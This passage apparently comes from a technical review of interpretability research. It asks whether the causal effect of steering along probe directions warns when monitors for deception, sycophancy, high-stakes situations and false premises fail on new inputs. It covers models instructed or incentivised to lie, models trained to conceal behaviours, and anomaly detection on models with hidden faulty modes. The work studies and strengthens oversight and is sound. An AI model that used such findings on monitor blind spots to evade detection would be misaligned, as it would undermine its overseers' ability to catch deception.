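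Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both measures flipped 12.1%, or two-thirds as many. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped 6.8%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 0.7%. Alignment alone poorly predicted a feature's effect on answers, partly because it ignores how active the feature is. Removing a different set of 16 features, chosen by taking activity into account as well as alignment, flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction.

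So the direction affected the model, and a few features could account for most of that effect. If those features were inactive on new inputs, the effect would drop even if the probe stayed accurate.

The model was less deceptive in this experiment than the instruction suggests. On one set of 800 statements, it answered "True" to 710 and was right 40% of the time, whereas a model that reliably lied would almost never be right. Removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, partly because the model had given few "False" answers to begin with. The removal flipped about 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones.

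The effect also varied by subject. Tiwari and colleagues used six kinds of statement and their negations, which made twelve categories with 70 statements each in this part of the experiment. Removing the shared features flipped 24% of the answers in the most affected category, which involved Spanish translations, and none in two others. None of the twelve categories was new to the probe, so distribution shift didn't cause this difference. A tester who validated the check on Spanish translations and then moved to one of the unaffected categories would have seen the effect disappear. That would have been a false alarm if the probe was still accurate there, but the overall AUROC of 0.98 doesn't show its accuracy in each category.

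The researchers chose features on half the statements and removed them on the other half. This flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. The effect evidently holds on new examples, but the test does not show that both accuracy and effect hold under a shift, because the only new inputs were statements of the same kinds.

### False premises in Minerva-7B

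In the other September study, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) examined how Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, handles false information in a question. They worded a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways. Some prompts stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, while others presupposed it, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The model went along with 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the question presupposed them, but with only one to four in each of the other four framings.

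For 25 of the wrong answers, the correct word was still among the top ten candidates when the researchers translated activations from layers 19 to 29 into words. Removing the false word's direction from those layers and having the model answer again restored the correct answer in 11 cases, while removing a random direction restored none.

They then trained a linear probe for false premises by logistic regression on 640 prompts about 64 other facts. The prompts included a true version of every false premise. At layer 10, the probe was 77% accurate on facts outside its training data. Removing its direction restored none of the 25 correct answers and changed only three replies.

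Davide and Collovà conclude that being able to decode a concept does not imply being able to control what the model says. That is fair in general, but their 11-to-0 result is weaker evidence for it than it appears. They removed the probe's direction in layers 19 to 29, where probes were only about 61% accurate, instead of at layer 10. The false-word direction also has a built-in advantage, because it is tied to the word the answer needs to avoid. When they removed the correct word's direction on prompts the model had answered correctly, the word disappeared from the answer in 99 of 116 cases.

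Removing the direction was also an odd way to test this probe. The direction distinguishes false premises from true ones, so removing it deletes a signal that the premise is false, and there is little reason to expect that to help the model correct the falsehood. A more natural test would be to push the activations towards "false premise" and check whether the model becomes more likely to object.

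The test used new facts but the same five framings, so the shift is very mild at most. Without an effect on familiar prompts, the test also produces none of the four outcomes. Changing the framing could create a real shift. A tester could train the probe on openly stated falsehoods, confirm that steering along its direction makes the model object to them, and then repeat both measurements on presupposed falsehoods. The model's behaviour changes sharply between these two kinds of prompt, and the tester knows which premises are false, so the experiment could yield all four numbers.

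## Deception and other directions tested on new inputs

Bajwa and Poesio measured both accuracy and causal effect for the same kinds of direction, on familiar and new inputs, which the truth experiments did not do. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include all four measurements for deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy. In most of these tests the causal effect was smaller on new inputs, and it fell most on a set that the probes still classified almost perfectly.

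### Deception in two new settings

The deception probes were trained on 306 true facts. In each training pair, one system prompt called the model an honest assistant and the other called it a deceptive one. Both replies gave the same fact, cut off five words before its end. The probes read only the reply, so they had to detect how the system prompt changed the model's processing of identical words.

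Bajwa and Poesio then tested the probes on two other sets:

- **AI Liar** has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. In one, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The reply is the same in both versions, but the system prompt makes it true in one and false in the other.
- **Roleplaying** has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. A student who missed a deadline, for instance, either admits to poor time management or invents a grandmother's surgery. Here the scenario stays the same and the replies differ.

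The table compares three kinds of direction. The attention probe is a form of logistic regression that also learns how much weight to give each token, while the other two average over tokens. The NIEs are measured with a push of two class gaps towards deception.

| Direction | Measure | Familiar | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | AUROC | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
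| | NIE | 1.53 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Attention | AUROC | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |
| | NIE | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Logistic regression | AUROC | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| | NIE | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.04 |

For all three directions, the causal effect is larger on the new set where the probe is less accurate. This holds for pushes of both half a gap and one gap. A tester who used the effect to decide which set to label first would have chosen AI Liar, where the probes were accurate enough to need little checking.

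Of the four outcomes, AI Liar is a false alarm and Roleplaying is a correct warning, at least for the first two directions. The difference-in-means direction lost 97% of its effect on AI Liar and 77% on Roleplaying, so any reasonable threshold would have triggered an alarm on both. The logistic regression direction had too little effect on familiar inputs for the check to apply.

The false alarm may occur because the model can judge an AI Liar transcript by comparing the reply with the facts in the system prompt. If so, steering along a direction learned from "honest" and "deceptive" personas need not change its judgment, even though the direction still separates the two versions. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the high accuracy on AI Liar to its resemblance to the training data, since in both, only the context makes the reply deceptive.

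### How firm is the reversed order?

The difference in accuracy between the two datasets is well supported. The 95% interval for the difference-in-means probe is 0.97 to 1.00 on AI Liar and 0.61 to 0.69 on Roleplaying, so even 54 examples are enough to show a difference. The evidence for the causal comparison is much weaker, because the push was applied only to honest transcripts, of which AI Liar has 27, and the NIEs have no error bars.

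Some of the effect on Roleplaying may also come from disruption. Pushing two gaps away from deception should have lowered the NIE there, but it raised it by 0.12. The two-way slope described earlier, which cancels changes common to both directions of push, is 0.44 on familiar inputs, 0.06 on Roleplaying and 0.03 on AI Liar. The order is still reversed, but more importantly, nearly all of the effect disappeared on both new sets.

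The NIE's denominator is another source of doubt. It is the gap between the model's answers on honest and deceptive transcripts, which differs between sets, and Bajwa and Poesio report only the ratio. If the gap is twice as wide on AI Liar as on Roleplaying, the same change in output would produce half the NIE, which is enough to explain the difference between the two slopes. A twofold gap would not explain the difference at a push of +2, which would require a gap nearly eight times as wide.

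The experiment is good evidence that the effect can collapse while a deception probe keeps working. It is only suggestive evidence that the effect tends to rank new inputs backwards, because establishing that tendency would take many more than two sets.

### High-stakes conversations

The second behaviour was recognising high-stakes situations, such as a dam that may fail. The probes were trained on single user messages written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and Bajwa and Poesio tested them on 2,984 real multi-turn conversations. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for familiar inputs and the second is for the new conversations.

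| Direction | AUROC | NIE at 0.5 | NIE at 1 | NIE at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.962, 0.737 | 1.32, 0.23 | 1.54, 0.72 | 1.57, 1.34 |
| Attention | 0.996, 0.755 | 0.84, 0.10 | 1.30, 0.25 | 1.54, 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 0.993, 0.774 | 0.59, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.12 | 1.39, 0.32 |

The AUROCs understate the loss of accuracy in practice. With the cut-off set on each dataset to flag 1% of low-stakes inputs, the attention probe caught 94% of high-stakes inputs in the familiar data but only 7% in the new conversations.

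The difference-in-means direction kept 85% of its effect with a push of two gaps, so the test seems to have missed the probe's failure. With a push of half a gap, the direction kept only 17%, and the test seems to have warned of the failure correctly. The same direction, model and data therefore support opposite conclusions depending on the size of the push, which the tester has to choose in advance.

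The strong push is less informative because it can saturate the answers on familiar inputs and so hide a large loss of sensitivity on new ones. On familiar inputs, doubling the push from one gap to two raised the NIE by only 0.03, so the model's answers had almost reached their limit. On the new conversations, the answers were still shifting and had nearly caught up with those on familiar inputs.

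But the weak push may make the loss look larger than it is. On familiar inputs, pushing towards low stakes lowered the NIE to −4.30, so the answers spanned 5.87 natural gaps. The probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" must lie between −1 and 1, so the natural gap there was at most 0.34. If the two extremes were near-certain "no" and near-certain "yes", the unsteered model gave about a 73% probability of "yes" even to low-stakes inputs. On the new conversations, pushing towards low stakes lowered the NIE by only 0.08, which suggests the model was already answering "no" almost every time.

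A small push changes a probability near zero very little, so part of the fall from 1.32 to 0.23 could come from the model's starting probability rather than the probe. Measuring the change in log-odds would largely remove this ambiguity, but readers can't calculate that change from the published averages.

The effect of steering along the attention and logistic-regression directions fell by more than half at every strength. A developer would probably deploy one of these two, since they were also the best detectors on the new conversations. Steering along either would have correctly warned a tester, but a tester who chose the difference in means for its stronger effect might have missed the failure at +2.

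### What the model wrote

For high stakes, the ratings Claude Haiku 4.5, the AI judge, gave the model's own replies agree with accuracy better than the NIE at +2 does. The same push along the difference in means raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54 out of 10 on familiar prompts, but only from 1.67 to 2.38 on new ones, an increase about four-fifths smaller.

Steering along the deception direction hardly changed the replies. Ratings on AI Liar stayed within 1.4 points of the unsteered 2.1, and those on Roleplaying stayed within 1.3 points of the unsteered 6.7. The unsteered rating on Roleplaying was high because removing the honest reply leaves a scenario with an incentive to lie and nothing that tells the model to resist it, so the model often lied without steering.

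There is no rating for deception on familiar inputs, because all the prompts were identical once the replies were removed. The flat ratings on the new sets therefore don't show that an effect was lost. Each rating averages only 24 replies, and nobody checked the judge against human raters.

### Sycophancy and the choice of cut-off

The sycophancy probes were trained on replies to professors who stated beliefs about cities, Spanish words, companies and other facts. The new inputs replaced these beliefs with arithmetic ones, such as "I believe 18 - 12 = 5", and kept the rest of the format. The attention direction's NIE at +2 fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.77, and at +1 it rose from 0.36 to 0.54. Its AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.861.

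Whether the check succeeded depends on how the monitor will be used. If failure means an AUROC below 0.85, both measures held and the check was right. But at a cut-off that flags 1% of candid replies, the probe caught 86% of sycophantic replies in the familiar data and only 5% in the arithmetic. If the monitor has to keep false positives that rare, the probe failed on the arithmetic and the steady effect did not reveal it.

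The difference-in-means direction was too erratic to judge. Its NIE was positive at half a gap, negative at one gap and positive again at two. The logistic regression direction had almost no effect on familiar inputs.

### Limits of a small model and mismatched layers

For all three behaviours, Bajwa and Poesio fitted a new direction at each of the five layers they steered, rather than steering along the exact direction they used for detection. For high stakes and sycophancy, those layers come well before the one the probe reads. A strong steering effect at layers 6 to 10 could easily survive a shift that damages what a probe reads at layer 20.

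Model size matters too. Bajwa and Poesio note that earlier researchers' probes on 70-billion-parameter Llama models reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying and about 0.96 on the high-stakes conversations. In a model of that size, the causal check might have had few failures to detect.

### From instructed to spontaneous deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* also tests both detection and steering across a shift, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It uses instructed prompts, which order the model to deceive, and spontaneous ones, which only give it an incentive to. In one spontaneous example, the model is asked to compile a factory's safety logs and is told that reporting an injury will bring heavy fines.

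Steering had about the same effect on spontaneous prompts as on instructed ones. Adding a direction from the instructed data raised the average fabrication score, out of 100, from 0.4 to 78.3 on instructed prompts that asked for honesty, and from 6.2 to 84.8 on spontaneous prompts. Adding any of six random directions of the same length left the spontaneous average between 3.9 and 7.3.

Detection held up less well than steering, and how much less depended on what the probe had to detect. Probes trained on instructed data separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUROC of 1.000 on instructed data and, in the best version, 0.918 on spontaneous data. Probes that also had to classify the type of deception did much worse. They correctly classified every instructed fabrication but only 16% of spontaneous ones, while still correctly classifying over 99% of honest replies. A monitor for fabrication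 would have missed most spontaneous cases, even though steering along a fabrication direction still worked as well as ever.

This resembles a missed failure, but the probe and steering directions differ in several ways. The probes used logistic regression on the reply's tokens at layer 35, while the steering used differences in means at the prompt's last token, at layers 19 to 32. On spontaneous data, a probe at that last prompt token was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.604), yet directions taken from that token steered better overall than directions taken from the reply.

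The size of the steering effect was also a poor guide to how well a probe could detect the behaviour in a study of whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint in the question. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that steering raised acknowledgement in Gemma-3 12B by 0.26 on one benchmark, 0.10 on a second and 0.06 on a third. Across four types of hint on the third benchmark, the size of the effect was unrelated to the probe's AUROC in any model. Four types are very few. Each type also had its own probe, so the result concerns how well the behaviour can be detected in each setting, not how well one probe transfers.

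### A feature for names

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found that the effect of the intervention fell by half while detection stayed perfect. The experiment used GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a pen to", which the model should continue with "Mary". It did not involve deception, and it tested features from a sparse autoencoder instead of a linear probe's direction.

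The autoencoder split the activation at the last word into 1,024 features. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right continuation and nearly inactive when the other person's name was. Munigety treated each of ten such features as a monitor for the model's answer. To measure a feature's causal effect, he removed its contribution and recorded how far the right name's logit fell relative to the wrong one's.

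He then changed the places and objects in the prompts. In a second version, he also changed the sentence structure, to "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a pen to".

| Prompts | Detection (AUROC) | Drop in logit difference after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| New places and objects | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| New sentence structure | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The model still solved the task in the new structure, and the attention head that contributes most to the answer worked almost as before. The features stayed at about 80 to 90% of their usual activity. If a feature's effect is proportional to its activity, this lower activity would reduce the drop only to between 0.71 and 0.80, so most of the reduction to 0.42 needs another explanation.

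Redundancy is a likely explanation. Even on the original prompts, the model was still correct 98% of the time after fifteen features were removed at once, so the name must also reach the output by other routes. If the new structure makes the model rely more on those routes, each feature would affect the answer less but still indicate which name is coming.

The effect halved but the monitors did not fail, so on the evidence available the drop was a false alarm. It would count as an early warning only if the monitors failed on a still more unusual sentence, and Munigety tried no further rewording. Nothing in the results for individual features suggests that the weakest were about to fail. The feature for "Sid" lost about 90% of its effect and the feature for "Mary" lost about 20%, yet both still had perfect scores.

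However, the detection test was too easy to reveal a slow decline, because its negative examples were prompts that did not contain the name. A harder test would have used prompts in which the name belongs to the giver, since that distinction defined the features. The share of negative prompts that the monitors wrongly flagged did rise slightly, from 1% to 3% with the new words and 4% with the new structure. But most of this rise came with the new words, where the causal effect had barely changed.

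The size of the drop is also uncertain. In another part of the study, removing a feature on ordinary prompts lowered the logit difference by about 0.67 on average, against the baseline of 0.89 used here. For "Sid" it was 0.34, against 0.85 here. If 0.67 is the baseline, the effect fell by a little over a third instead of a half. A tester should repeat the measurement on familiar inputs several times before treating a fall of this size as meaningful.

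### A readable signal that did not control choices

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that stayed readable on new prompts but had no reliable effect on the model's choices in the first place. They were studying the realization effect, a pattern in human gambling. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a falling share they have not sold, and less after a loss they have settled.

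Walsh and Barkett wrote matched pairs of prompts that differed in whether the gain or loss was open or settled, and used the difference in means at layer 18 across 756 pairs as their direction. The settled prompt scored higher in 89% of those pairs and in 91% of another 756 held-out pairs. They also had another model, DeepSeek, write new prompts. The direction ordered 93% of 28 new pairs correctly, and 75% of 12 pairs that asked for a bet or an investment choice. The signal evidently generalised, though 12 pairs are too few to measure how well.

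Steering along the direction did not produce the expected changes in risk-taking. The model chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. At every steering strength, the median change was zero for both choices. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when Walsh and Barkett steered towards "settled", and by 12 when they steered towards "open". If the direction controlled the choice, the wager should have risen in one case and fallen in the other.

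The unsteered answers support the same conclusion. Within matched pairs, the difference along the direction was almost uncorrelated with the difference in wager (a correlation of 0.07) or in risk level (0.001). The model apparently represents whether an outcome is settled but doesn't use that information to choose a bet.

The steering test was fairly narrow, since it used one layer and changed only the last token. The result also depended on the question. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each outcome as open or settled, a push of 100 towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and the opposite push lowered it to 12%. The effect is small, and some of these prompts repeated their instructions by mistake, but both pushes moved the answers in the expected direction. A tester who wanted to monitor this concept should measure steering's effect on such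 a label rather than on the wager, where there was no effect that could later weaken.

Someone who steered only on the new prompts would have found no effect and might have concluded that a working probe had failed. They could make the same mistake with the deception probe in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), which kept an AUROC of 1.00 on new subjects even though adding or subtracting its direction failed in all eight attempts. All the lies in that test shared one prompt template, so the probe may have been detecting the template.

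A better test would use a probe that works under one shift in inputs and fails under another. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes such a case. After the model was trained on wrong answers, a probe could still detect dishonesty on a different benchmark but not when the original questions were paraphrased. The steering results were inconclusive, so they don't show whether the causal effect would also have differed between the two shifts.

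### An honesty direction that kept its effect

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* provides the most favourable evidence that a causal effect can survive large shifts in the inputs. The researchers used logistic regression to fit a direction in Llama-3.3-70B on 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and a user asked about it. The system prompt told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect.

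The experiments used three kinds of steering at layer 26. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only tokens whose projection falls on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. Target steering moves each of these tokens to a fixed point far on the honest side, and mirror steering reflects each one across the boundary by an amount that grows with its distance from the boundary.

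On new scenarios of the same kind, a judge scored the model's honesty at 24 out of 100 when the prompt told it to deflect and 93 when the prompt told it to be truthful. Steering the deflecting model raised its score to 75 with the uniform method, 77 with the target method and 62 with the mirror method. The researchers then applied the same direction in four other settings:

| Setting | Measure | No steering | Target | Mirror |
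|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie | Honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us, a game in which impostors must deceive the crew | Games won by the crew | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench, models trained to conceal a behaviour | Behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| A model made broadly misaligned by training on risky financial advice | Honest answers on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

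In the last two settings, the model had received further training after the researchers found the direction. This training did not weaken the effect in the two MASK rows, where target steering raised honesty by about 28 percentage points before the training and 33 after it.

Successful steering depended on a good direction. On AuditBench, the investigator uncovered only 35 to 39% of the hidden behaviours when steering with the honesty direction supplied with the original benchmark, slightly fewer than with no steering. A weak effect in a new setting may therefore be due more to a poor choice of direction than to a change in how the model represents honesty.

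In the Among Us experiment, some of the crew's 95% win rate under target steering may come from impostors who played badly. The researchers steered only the impostors and attributed the crew's extra wins to honesty, on the grounds that neither target nor mirror steering measurably reduces ability. But in their own tests, target steering lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, by 16 points. Mirror steering lowered it by only about 3 points, so the crew's 80% win rate under mirror steering is better evidence that honesty helped them win.

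The pushes were also far larger than any natural variation. The target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest activation, and uniform steering added four class gaps. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes results show that a strong push can hide a loss of sensitivity. An honesty direction that still works at these strengths might therefore have lost much of its effect at half a gap, but none of the four settings was tested with a push that small.

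The study doesn't report the probe's accuracy in the four settings, so it can't show that the probe still detected dishonesty where steering worked. The Llama results suggest it might not have. Activations for ordinary exam questions and everyday requests often fell near or below the boundary between honest and dishonest, which is why target steering damaged the model's general ability. A monitor using that boundary would flag much of this harmless text as dishonest, even though steering along the same direction still made the model more honest.

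## Checking a single new input

A monitor is applied to one input at a time, and an average effect over a set can hide the few inputs on which the monitor fails. Huang and colleagues best predicted a model's mistakes with a causal test for a single input, which they call counterfactual simulation. Their results are the strongest evidence that a causal test can give a useful warning on unfamiliar inputs, though their method can't be used directly to check a probe.

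### How counterfactual simulation works

The tester needs a task that the model usually gets right and a hypothesis about an intermediate result that it computes along the way. The preparation uses only familiar inputs:

1. Collect inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Pair them at random. For each pair, work out what the answer to one input (the base) would be if its intermediate result had the value from the other (the source).
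3. Search for a subspace, meaning a set of directions, such that copying the activation's component in that subspace from source to base produces that answer.

If the rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, copying replaces the base activation h_b with

h_b + QᵀQ(h_s − h_b)

where h_s is the source activation. With a single direction, this is the swap between two inputs described earlier. The search adjusts Q to make the expected answers as probable as possible and leaves the model's weights alone. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs per task.

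The tester can then check a new input:

1. Run the model on it and infer from its answer what the intermediate result should have been.
2. Copy the new input's component into several trusted inputs, one at a time.
3. Record the share of runs that give the expected answer. A low share warns that the model's answer to the new input is probably wrong.

A model that gets a new input right has probably used the same method as on familiar inputs, so the copied component should work as it did there. If the model never computed a clear intermediate result, or got its answer another way, the results of the trusted runs should often conflict with that answer. The test doesn't require a correct answer for the new input, and preparing it doesn't require examples of the model's mistakes, as training a probe to predict errors would.

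### A worked example with prices

In the price-range task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answers 96% of questions like "Does the following item cost between $5.00 and $9.00?" The hypothesis is that it checks the price against each bound separately and answers "yes" only if both checks pass. Huang and colleagues located the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, at the whole-number part of the item's price.

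Suppose a new prompt gives its prices in lira and the model answers "yes". If the model used the two checks, the item must have passed both. The tester copies the checks into trusted prompts that ask about a range of $5 to $9:

| Trusted item | Usual answer | Check copied from the new prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | No, too cheap | Lower bound | Yes |
| $12 | No, too expensive | Upper bound | Yes |
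| $7 | Yes | Either | Yes |

If 19 of 20 such runs give the expected answer, the score is 0.95 and the tester has some reason to trust the "yes". If only 6 do, the score is 0.30 and the "yes" probably didn't come from the two checks.

The test can miss a confident mistake. Suppose the lira item was too cheap, but the model misjudged it and stored a clear "pass" for the lower bound. The trusted answers would then change as expected. The tester could avoid this by working out the correct value of each check from the prices, but that means solving the task, which defeats the purpose when the answer is hard to verify.

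### Results under ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with two shifts each. Besides the price task, these were finding the name that appears only once in a sentence, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and obeying an instruction to hide any knowledge of Harry Potter. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and AUROC measured how well each method separated them.

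Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, with the average gain of 13.84% mentioned earlier. The table shows three of its wins and both of its losses. The confidence column gives the best result from four ways of scoring the model's output probabilities.

| Task and shift | Counterfactual simulation | Probe at last prompt token | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
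| Prices: dollars to lira | 0.856 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Names: American to Chinese | 0.997 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| Countries: different examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.858 | 0.739 |
| MMLU: options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.761 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.860 | 0.830 | 0.931 |

Accuracy on familiar inputs would have been a bad guide to which method to use. On dollar prices, the probe predicted the model's errors better than counterfactual simulation did (0.955 against 0.907), but the probe's performance dropped far more when the currency changed. Averaged over the tasks, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar inputs to 0.71 on shifted ones.

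A probe can lose this much even if the information it needs is still in the activations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that probes for the correctness of a model's output transferred poorly to new kinds of data, especially long answers, while probes trained on the new data could still do well. The relation between activations and correctness had changed, so the old direction no longer predicted correctness well.

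Some of the eight wins were narrow. On the reworded Harry Potter prompt, counterfactual simulation scored 0.772, with a standard deviation of 0.056 across repeats, while confidence scored 0.739. The win on lira prices depended on extracting the "yes" or "no" from a long reply. A simpler version that scored the probability of the reply's opening tokens got 0.624, no better than the probe.

The balanced test sets also make the method look more useful than it would be in deployment, where wrong answers are rarer. On lira prices, the model was right 91% of the time. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.856 allows a threshold that flags 77% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 such answers, it would flag about 70 wrong ones and 205 right ones, so three in four flagged answers would be right.

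A test for early warning needs a graded series of shifts, and the country task comes closest to providing one. Huang and colleagues started each prompt with two example cities from a single country and varied the country. The model's accuracy was 89% with examples from Vietnam, fell steadily through five other countries, and reached 72% with Suriname. From Vietnam to Suriname, one confidence measure's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.693. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation, the causal test, stayed between 0.916 and 0.947, so it ranked individual answers about as well under the most damaging shift as under the mildest. The series included no probe, and an AUROC calculated within each step doesn't show whether the average causal score would have dropped before the model's accuracy did.

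### Where the gain comes from

Counterfactual simulation needs an extra model run for every trusted input, and for long replies each run has to generate many tokens. Huang and colleagues skipped it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute it required.

They also tried value probing, a method that takes less compute and keeps the subspace but drops the copying. A linear classifier predicts the intermediate result from the component in the subspace, and its confidence is the score. Under the ten shifts, value probing averaged only 0.75. An ordinary probe that predicted correctness from the activations at the intermediate result's location averaged 0.78, against 0.71 for the probe at the last prompt token. Causal tests therefore helped find a better place for a probe, at least on the three tasks where that place was not the last token.

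Copying outperformed value probing by the most on Chinese names, at 0.997 against 0.611. This is probably because value probing only tests whether the intermediate result is clear, whereas counterfactual simulation also compares it with the model's answer. Only counterfactual simulation would therefore detect a model that stores a clear result and then gives a different answer.

Copying may be unnecessary when the answer is yes or no. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, adapted both methods to models that judge whether a program is correct. They used the methods to predict whether each verdict was right, with 16 trusted programs per check. They trained the methods on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on different problems in another of the three.

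For Qwen3-Coder-30B, value probing did best under this shift. Its AUROC was 0.09 above that of the model's confidence (0.11 on familiar inputs) and, on average, 0.04 above that of the best non-causal method. The researchers conclude that the gain comes from the learned subspace, not the intervention. But no method stood out for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and none reliably predicted correct verdicts when the shift was between algorithmic puzzles and practical tasks that call software libraries, in either direction. The large gains in Huang and colleagues' experiments evidently don't carry over to every model and task.

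Some predictions succeed without any intervention. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to recognise balanced parentheses, using training data that fitted more than one rule. They could predict the models' behaviour on new inputs just by observing attention patterns. This was a toy task, but the result counts against the idea that only causal tests can predict behaviour under a distribution shift.

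### Why it doesn't transfer directly to a probe

A tester can't check a truth probe in the same way, by copying a new statement's component along the probe's direction into trusted statements. The new statement affects the trusted runs only through that component, which is the probe's score measured from the training average. Two new statements with the same score would therefore produce identical results, even if the probe was right about one and wrong about the other. The tester could compare the results with the model's own answer to the new statement, but could make the same check without copying by comparing the probe's score with that answer. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem because their subspace is not the probe under test and can have many dimensions (256 for the name task).

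To learn more than the probe's score, the tester has to intervene on the new input. The label-free measure described earlier gives an effect, e, for each input, so the tester can steer in both directions on one new statement and compare its e with the values for familiar statements. This comparison is noisy. In the earlier made-up example, familiar inputs had a mean effect of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40. If the effects follow a bell curve, a new input with half the usual effect still has a larger effect than about 16% of familiar ones. The tester therefore can't conclude much from a fall of that size on one input, although it would be unmistakable in an average over 200 inputs.

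Counterfactual simulation also needs a known mechanism. The two price checks are easy to state, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model decides to deceive. Partial knowledge of the mechanism can be enough. For MMLU, the only shared mechanism Huang and colleagues could use was the choice of an option by its position. Counterfactual simulation still outperformed confidence when they added a misleading fifth option (0.810 against 0.770), but confidence did slightly better on ordinary MMLU questions (0.810 against 0.785).

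The ten shifts favoured the method in one respect, because Huang and colleagues chose ones that made the model less accurate without changing how the task should be solved. If the model solved a new kind of input correctly by another route, the trusted runs would count against its answer and the test would give a false alarm.

A strong causal effect did not guarantee a good prediction either. In general, the more reliably a subspace controlled the model's answers on familiar inputs, the better it predicted errors, but this relationship broke down as control became nearly perfect. Some subspaces in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early results easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, it might represent an item's price correctly and then compare it wrongly with the range. A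 tester relying on such a subspace would be likely to miss failures, because the subspace's effect would stay strong while the answers got worse.

### Detecting unusual probe scores

A cheaper kind of warning uses no intervention and no labels for the new inputs. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues tried this on the models they had trained to answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob". They applied a probe at every layer and collected the resulting log-odds into one vector, x, for each prompt. From Alice's easy questions they calculated the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, and then scored each new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance:

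d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This distance is large when the scores form an unusual combination, even if each score is ordinary by itself. For example, if two layers' scores each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, a prompt that scores 2 at both layers has a distance of 2.1. A prompt that scores 2 at one layer and −2 at the other has a distance of 8.9, because the two scores almost never differ that much.

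The detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's without having seen any of Bob's. With logistic-regression probes, its AUROC averaged 0.94 over 11 datasets. The lowest scores, 0.78 to 0.85, were on the three datasets where the fine-tuned models behaved nearly the same for both names.

Part of that success may have come from the names in the prompts. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, note that every normal prompt mentioned Alice and every anomalous one mentioned Bob, so a detector could do well just by detecting that the name Alice was missing. They replaced each name with a set of 16 and tested the detectors on names absent from their trusted data. A detector that applied the Mahalanobis distance to whole activations then became worse at detecting anomalies on most datasets, and much worse on many.

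The later results also varied widely between models. One of the better detectors, which also had access to the unlabelled test prompts, averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks other than arithmetic, the Llama model's average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

Some detectors also used causal information, a fast estimate of how much ablating parts of the model would change its answer. Datasets that were easy for one kind of detector were typically easy for the others too, which suggests these estimates did not reveal a separate set of anomalies.

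The model's answer can be right even when the pattern of scores is unusual. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the 0.936 detector did nearly as well on questions where Alice and Bob agreed (0.926) as on those where they differed (0.964). It was apparently detecting that the model was in "Bob mode", regardless of the answer.

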